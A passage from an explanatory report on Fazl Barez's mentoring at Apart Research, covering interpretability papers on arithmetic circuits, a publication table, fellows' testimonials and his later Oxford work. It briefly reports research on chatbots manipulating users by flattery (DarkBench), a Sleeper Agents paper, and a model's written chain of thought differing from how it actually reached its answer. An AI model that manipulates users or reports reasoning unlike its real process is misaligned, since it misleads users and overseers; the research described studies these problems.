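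The DistilGPT2 results raise another doubt, because removing the supposedly crucial place-name neurons hurt the model less than removing the same number at random. Its score fell from 0.434 to 0.385 without the place-name neurons, and from 0.443 to 0.219 with random removal. After eight passes, the model that had lost its place-name neurons scored 0.507, well above where it started. This suggests that the original model had not finished learning, and that some of the "recovery" was probably just more training.

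### Do small-model findings carry over?

A small model with a narrow task is easy to check. Quirke and Barez knew the right answer to every sum and could work out in advance which ones the model would get wrong. Each experiment took a few minutes on one modest graphics card, which suited a remote fellowship with little money and let them train another network to see whether it used the same method.

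Large models can add quite differently from the networks Quirke studied, which had about 10 million parameters, did only arithmetic and received each digit as a separate token. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating it. In the latest revision of their paper, Quirke and colleagues state that they "make no transfer claim" and that the most advanced language models use different, mixed circuits.

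Peixu (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, traced Mistral-7B's trouble with long sums to attention heads that do not attend to the whole number. Adjusting the model while it ran raised its accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%, so the diagnosis was at least partly right. The failure loosely resembles the one-layer network's two-column limit, so some failures may be more alike than the methods.

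Lan's paper is the fellows' best evidence that something carries over between models, because it found similar heads in two language models of very different sizes. But Llama needed most of its layers of neurons to continue a sequence. Its circuits also had 80 to 100 parts, and the paper explains only a few of them.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. He was writing about far larger models, but the addition networks give one reason why. Ablating one part at a time missed a group of heads that duplicated each other, even in a network that only added and subtracted, and this kind of duplication increased as the numbers got longer. Quirke and colleagues could find what was missing because they knew what the network was supposed to compute, but nobody has such a specification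 for most of what a large language model does.

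## Barez's share of Apart's papers, and later work with its fellows

Apart Research's web page *Impactful AI safety research* lists 13 works dated from May 2023 to November 2024. Barez co-wrote ten of them, including *Sleeper Agents*. Anthropic led that paper, which was not a fellowship project, and Apart presumably lists it because Barez was one of its several dozen authors.

Clement Neo, a fellow, led one of the nine papers, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024). Neo, Cohen and Barez looked for neurons that each predict a specific next token, then for the attention heads that activate them. They found that some heads detect contexts in which the token is likely and activate the neuron that predicts it.

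The three works without Barez all date from autumn 2024 and are about testing models. For *Benchmark Inflation*, Jacob Haimes and colleagues wrote new questions matching an old benchmark to see how much of a model's score came from having seen the originals. Andrey Anurin and colleagues tested whether models could hack, and found that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed realistic challenges, while open-source models did worse. In *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, Hariharan, Majid and colleagues (2024) examined Meta's test of whether language models write insecure code. Many of the code samples that models had to complete contained comments about insecure practices, and removing the comments improved the models' results by 12.2% to 22.2%.

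Apart's list leaves out newer papers, although the same page shows hackathon projects from May 2026. The best known of the missing papers is DarkBench, which tests whether chatbots manipulate their users, for example by flattering them. ICLR accepted it as an oral presentation in 2025, which Apart says put it in the top 1.8%.

### Counting the papers

The table covers the 12 fellowship-era papers on Apart's list, plus DarkBench. Each paper counts once, even if it had several versions or titles. For instance, Quirke, Neo and Barez have renamed their paper on longer sums at least twice, once as *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024). The table excludes hackathon reports, forum posts and *Sleeper Agents*.

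| First appeared | First author | Subject | Type | Venue | Barez a co-author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Foote | Graphs of what activates a neuron | Interpretability | ICLR 2023 workshop | Yes |
| 2023 | Hoelscher-Obermaier | Side effects of model editing | Evaluation | Findings of ACL 2023 | Yes |
| 2023 | Marks | What human feedback teaches a model | Interpretability | NeurIPS 2024 | Yes |
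| 2023 | Quirke | Five-digit addition | Interpretability | ICLR 2024 | Yes |
| 2023 | Lan | Circuits for continuing sequences | Interpretability | EMNLP 2024 | Yes |
| 2023 | Garde | Website for browsing neurons | Interpretability | NeurIPS 2023 workshop | Yes |
| 2024 | Lo | Deleted concepts that return | Interpretability | Findings of ACL 2024 | Yes |
| 2024 | Quirke | Longer addition and subtraction | Interpretability | Preprint | Yes |
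| 2024 | Neo | Heads that activate word-predicting neurons | Interpretability | EMNLP 2024 | Yes |
| 2024 | Haimes | Inflated benchmark scores | Evaluation | Preprint | No |
| 2024 | Anurin | Models' hacking ability | Evaluation | Preprint | No |
| 2024 | Hariharan | Faults in a cybersecurity benchmark | Evaluation | EvalEval 2024 workshop | No |
| 2025 | Kran | Manipulation by chatbots | Evaluation | ICLR 2025 (oral) | No |

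Barez co-wrote 9 of the 13 papers, or 69%. These include all eight interpretability papers but only one of the five on evaluation. Including *Sleeper Agents* would make it 10 of 14.

In its proposal from about December 2023, Apart Research counted six papers by fellows that year. It also reported three papers accepted and five under review, but two of those five were not public, which leaves six. The table also has six papers from 2023, and they fit Apart's description, so they are very probably the same ones. Barez is an author of all six.

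Barez's share of everything Apart has published is lower. In November 2025, Apart Research told donors that 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications. Ten of the papers in the table were peer-reviewed, and Barez co-wrote eight of them. If Apart's figure includes workshop papers, as its 2023 figures did, he co-wrote at least 36% of the 22. He may also have co-written some of the other 12, but most of those probably date from after he left.

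The figure of 22 may have been out of date. Apart Research's home page, *From Idea to Impact*, lists the same 22 publications and 485 hackathon reports, but 42 sprints instead of 45. Apart seems to have updated the number of sprints for its donors but not the other two figures. Dividing 22 by 105 does not give a success rate, because several fellows usually share a paper and many had only just started. The home page lists 36 new fellows in three months.

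The author lists also give some idea of how much Barez did. He was last author on all nine preprints, though he and Cohen swapped places when Lo's paper came out at ACL. On at least six of the nine, a mark beside his name credits him with contributing as much as the first author. That is a lot of equal credit for a senior author with a part-time post. Either he worked closely on most of these projects or the teams were generous with credit. The marks were not automatic, since the DeepDecipher paper gives them to Garde and Kran but not to Barez.

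### From interpretability to evaluations

All eight interpretability papers first appeared between April 2023 and February 2024, and the four later papers are all about evaluations. Barez probably left around the time of this change, but Apart Research had already planned it, writing in the December 2023 proposal that it was extending its focus to technical governance and evaluations. Partners also influenced the subject. One hackathon with METR drew over 100 people and produced 230 ideas for evaluations and 28 working versions, according to Apart Research.

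Apart continued to work on interpretability after Barez left. *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing* (Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues, 2024) gives early results from a fellowship project on inputs altered to fool a model. Neo and Hoelscher-Obermaier mentored the project. Both had written papers with Barez, so he may have influenced it indirectly, but the fellowship could evidently run an interpretability project without him. In late 2025 Apart Research also reported a spotlight paper at a NeurIPS workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

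Barez returned to the problem in Lo's paper, how to remove a concept from a model permanently, in a paper he co-authored with Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025). Lo had deleted whole neurons. The new method, PISCES, splits the weights in a model's layers of neurons into features and removes those that belong to the concept. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it cut accuracy on the target concept to as little as 7.7% and was up to 41% more robust than leading methods.

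All of this fits the idea that Barez contributed to Apart's early focus on interpretability, though he probably strengthened an interest that Apart already had. Apart was already running an interpretability hackathon in November 2022, months before any document gives him a post there, and the fellows' first projects came out of such events.

### What former fellows credit

Philip Quirke called his time at Apart a "transformation", according to Apart Research's appeal to donors in November 2025. He had been an IT professional with no AI experience, and then produced five papers, won $90,000 in grants and worked at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and later at the AI company Martian. Luke Marks estimated that the fellowship had given him "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress", or progress he would not otherwise have made. He became a research fellow at Anthropic.

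Neither of them names Barez. In the longer version of Quirke's testimonial on Apart's home page, "they helped me" refers to Apart Research as a whole. Alex Foote, quoted on the same page, thanks "the Apart team" for guiding him through the first steps of two interpretability papers. Barez co-wrote papers with all three, so they may well be thanking him among others, but their words don't show how much of the help was his.

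Zainab Ali Majid, a fellow who co-wrote *Rethinking CyberSecEval* and did not publish with Barez, was just as grateful. She moved from digital forensics to founding a security company, and traces all of that work back to Apart. If fellows praise Apart in similar terms whether or not they published with Barez, their praise is better evidence of the programme's value than of his mentoring.

These stories are also selective. Apart used them in a fundraising appeal and described the full collection as its "best case studies", so fellows who gained little are unlikely to be in it. In the same appeal, Apart counts 30 placements at more than 20 organisations without separating fellows from people who only attended a hackathon. Sami Jawhar, for example, joined METR largely because of a hackathon project.

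In about December 2023, Apart Research wrote that two graduates of its fellowship were on track for positions with experienced AI safety researchers at Oxford. Barez is a likely connection because he was then leading safety research in Torr's group there, but Apart didn't name the graduates or the researchers they would work with.

### Why one mentor's effect is hard to isolate

Apart's hackathons are designed to pick out people who are likely to do well. Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, which describes the programme after Barez's time, reports that the top 5% to 20% of projects go on to the Studio and about 40% of Studio participants go on to the fellowship, so roughly 2% to 8% reach the fellowship. Participants have a median of 4.3 years of professional experience, and 74% are working professionals.

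Quirke fits that profile. He knew little about neural networks when he started, but he had worked as a software architect and managed teams of up to 30 people, according to FAR.AI's *Philip Quirke*. Someone with that experience might have found another way into AI safety, though perhaps more slowly.

Fellows also had other people to learn from. Kran and Hoelscher-Obermaier worked on the fellowship, and six of the nine papers with Barez have at least one more established academic as a co-author. Cohen is on three of them, Torr is on two, and Konstas, Nanda and David Krueger (then at Cambridge) are on others. Any of them could have supplied the idea or the criticism that made a paper publishable.

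Some of the credit for their help may belong to Barez, because he probably brought several of them in. He already worked with Cohen and Konstas outside Apart. In 2023 the three published a study with Miceli-Barone and colleagues, which found that language models failed to adjust when the names of standard Python functions were swapped, and that some larger models were more confident in their wrong answers than smaller ones. Recruiting Cohen may count as mentorship in the sense that a fellow gains from the introduction, but it is little evidence of Barez's own teaching.

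The first addition paper is the clearest evidence of Barez's mentoring, because he was the senior researcher and Quirke's only co-author. Quirke left the hackathon with an untested hypothesis, and some months later Quirke and Barez had written the paper that ICLR accepted. The original idea was Quirke's, and Kran and others at Apart also helped.

A comparison between teams would be better evidence than a single case, but Barez was on all six papers from 2023, so no published team from that year worked without him. Comparing Apart before and after he left is possible but not very informative. The fellowship kept publishing, and DarkBench got a rarer distinction than any paper with his name on it, so by then Apart could do without him. But by then it also had about four full-time staff and the Studio, and it relied mainly on research project managers, with "low-touch expert involvement". A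 larger and better organised Apart may have needed someone like Barez less than it did in 2023.

### Barez's later posts

Barez is now a senior researcher at Oxford. The Oxford Martin School lists him as lead of the Technical Safety Governance Lab in its AI Governance Initiative. Oxford's engineering department calls it the Technical Safety and Governance Lab and places it in Information Engineering, so the lab may belong to both. Oxford's Connected Life Summit also lists him as the initiative's technical director. He teaches courses on AI safety and on interpretability, and some of his research is on turning interpretability results into methods for auditing and regulating AI.

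He was also a research consultant at Anthropic. The Oxford Martin School lists that post in the past tense, without dates. *Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024, may have come out of that work.

Martian appointed him principal scientist in an advisory role while he kept his Oxford post, according to Plushcap's *Hiring Announcement*, a summary of Martian's blog post. He leads the company's $1 million prize for interpretability research, described on the summit's page as the largest open prize in the field. Martian is also linked to Apart through Quirke, who became a research lead at Martian, and through a fellowship that Apart has run with the company. None of the pages dates these moves, so it is unclear whether Barez, Quirke or Apart contacted Martian first.

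### Papers with former fellows

Barez has kept writing papers with several people he met through Apart. The *Interpretability* publication page of his lab, TSG Lab, lists ten papers, seven of which have at least one former fellow as an author. Three of those seven are Apart papers. The other four include one by Neo on how vision-language models process images (ICLR 2025), one by Marks on sparse autoencoders, and one by Lan on whether different language models have similar features.

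The fourth is *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), with Barez as first author and Lan and Neo among his 15 co-authors. They argue that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, should not be read as an explanation of how it reached that answer, though many people read it that way. A model can reach an answer in one way and write down another. In their view, a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation, and researchers should check it against what happens inside the model. The fellowship papers had attempted that kind of internal check on much simpler tasks.

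Marks and Amir Abdullah, who had led the paper on human feedback with Barez, worked with him again on a study of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations while it runs. The usual method adds a separate adjustment for each behaviour, such as a formal tone, and these adjustments can interfere with one another. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to recognise all the behaviours from the activations, and used it to calculate a single adjustment for any combination of them. Their method did better than strong alternatives on three families of models.

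Lan, Quirke and Abdullah all worked with Barez on *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for ACL 2026. They argue that the field has no standard way to check its experiments, so people in medicine or autonomous driving cannot rely on the findings. They cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different to compare.

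They propose three additions to ordinary peer review:

1. A shared platform where researchers can post replications, criticism and negative results at any time, and revise them.
2. Guidelines that experts draw up from the practices that work well on the platform.
3. A system that records which arguments each claim depends on, so that readers can see what else is in doubt when one of them fails.

Quirke and Barez had experienced the problem themselves. A later revision of their arithmetic paper showed that its method had missed a group of attention heads, which a reader of the earlier version could not easily have discovered.

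Barez has also connected interpretability with the evaluation work that Apart took up after he left. In a workshop paper, he and his co-authors argue that testing only a model's outputs can miss faulty mechanisms behind correct answers (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They want interpretability to become part of evaluation, but only if its claims are reproducible, predictive and falsifiable.

These repeated collaborations are in one way better evidence than the testimonials, since nobody wrote the papers to raise money for Apart, and people seldom keep publishing with a mentor who didn't help them. But they involve only a few of the fellows. Foote, Garde and Lo, for example, are not named on any of the later papers listed by the lab or on Barez's page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language research.

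Some of the former fellows also publish together without him. Quirke, Neo, Marks and Abdullah worked with Abir Harrasse on *TinySQL* (2025), a set of exercises in turning plain English into database queries. They meant it as a middle step between toy problems like addition and the complexity of a large language model. They trained models of 33 million to 1 billion parameters on it.
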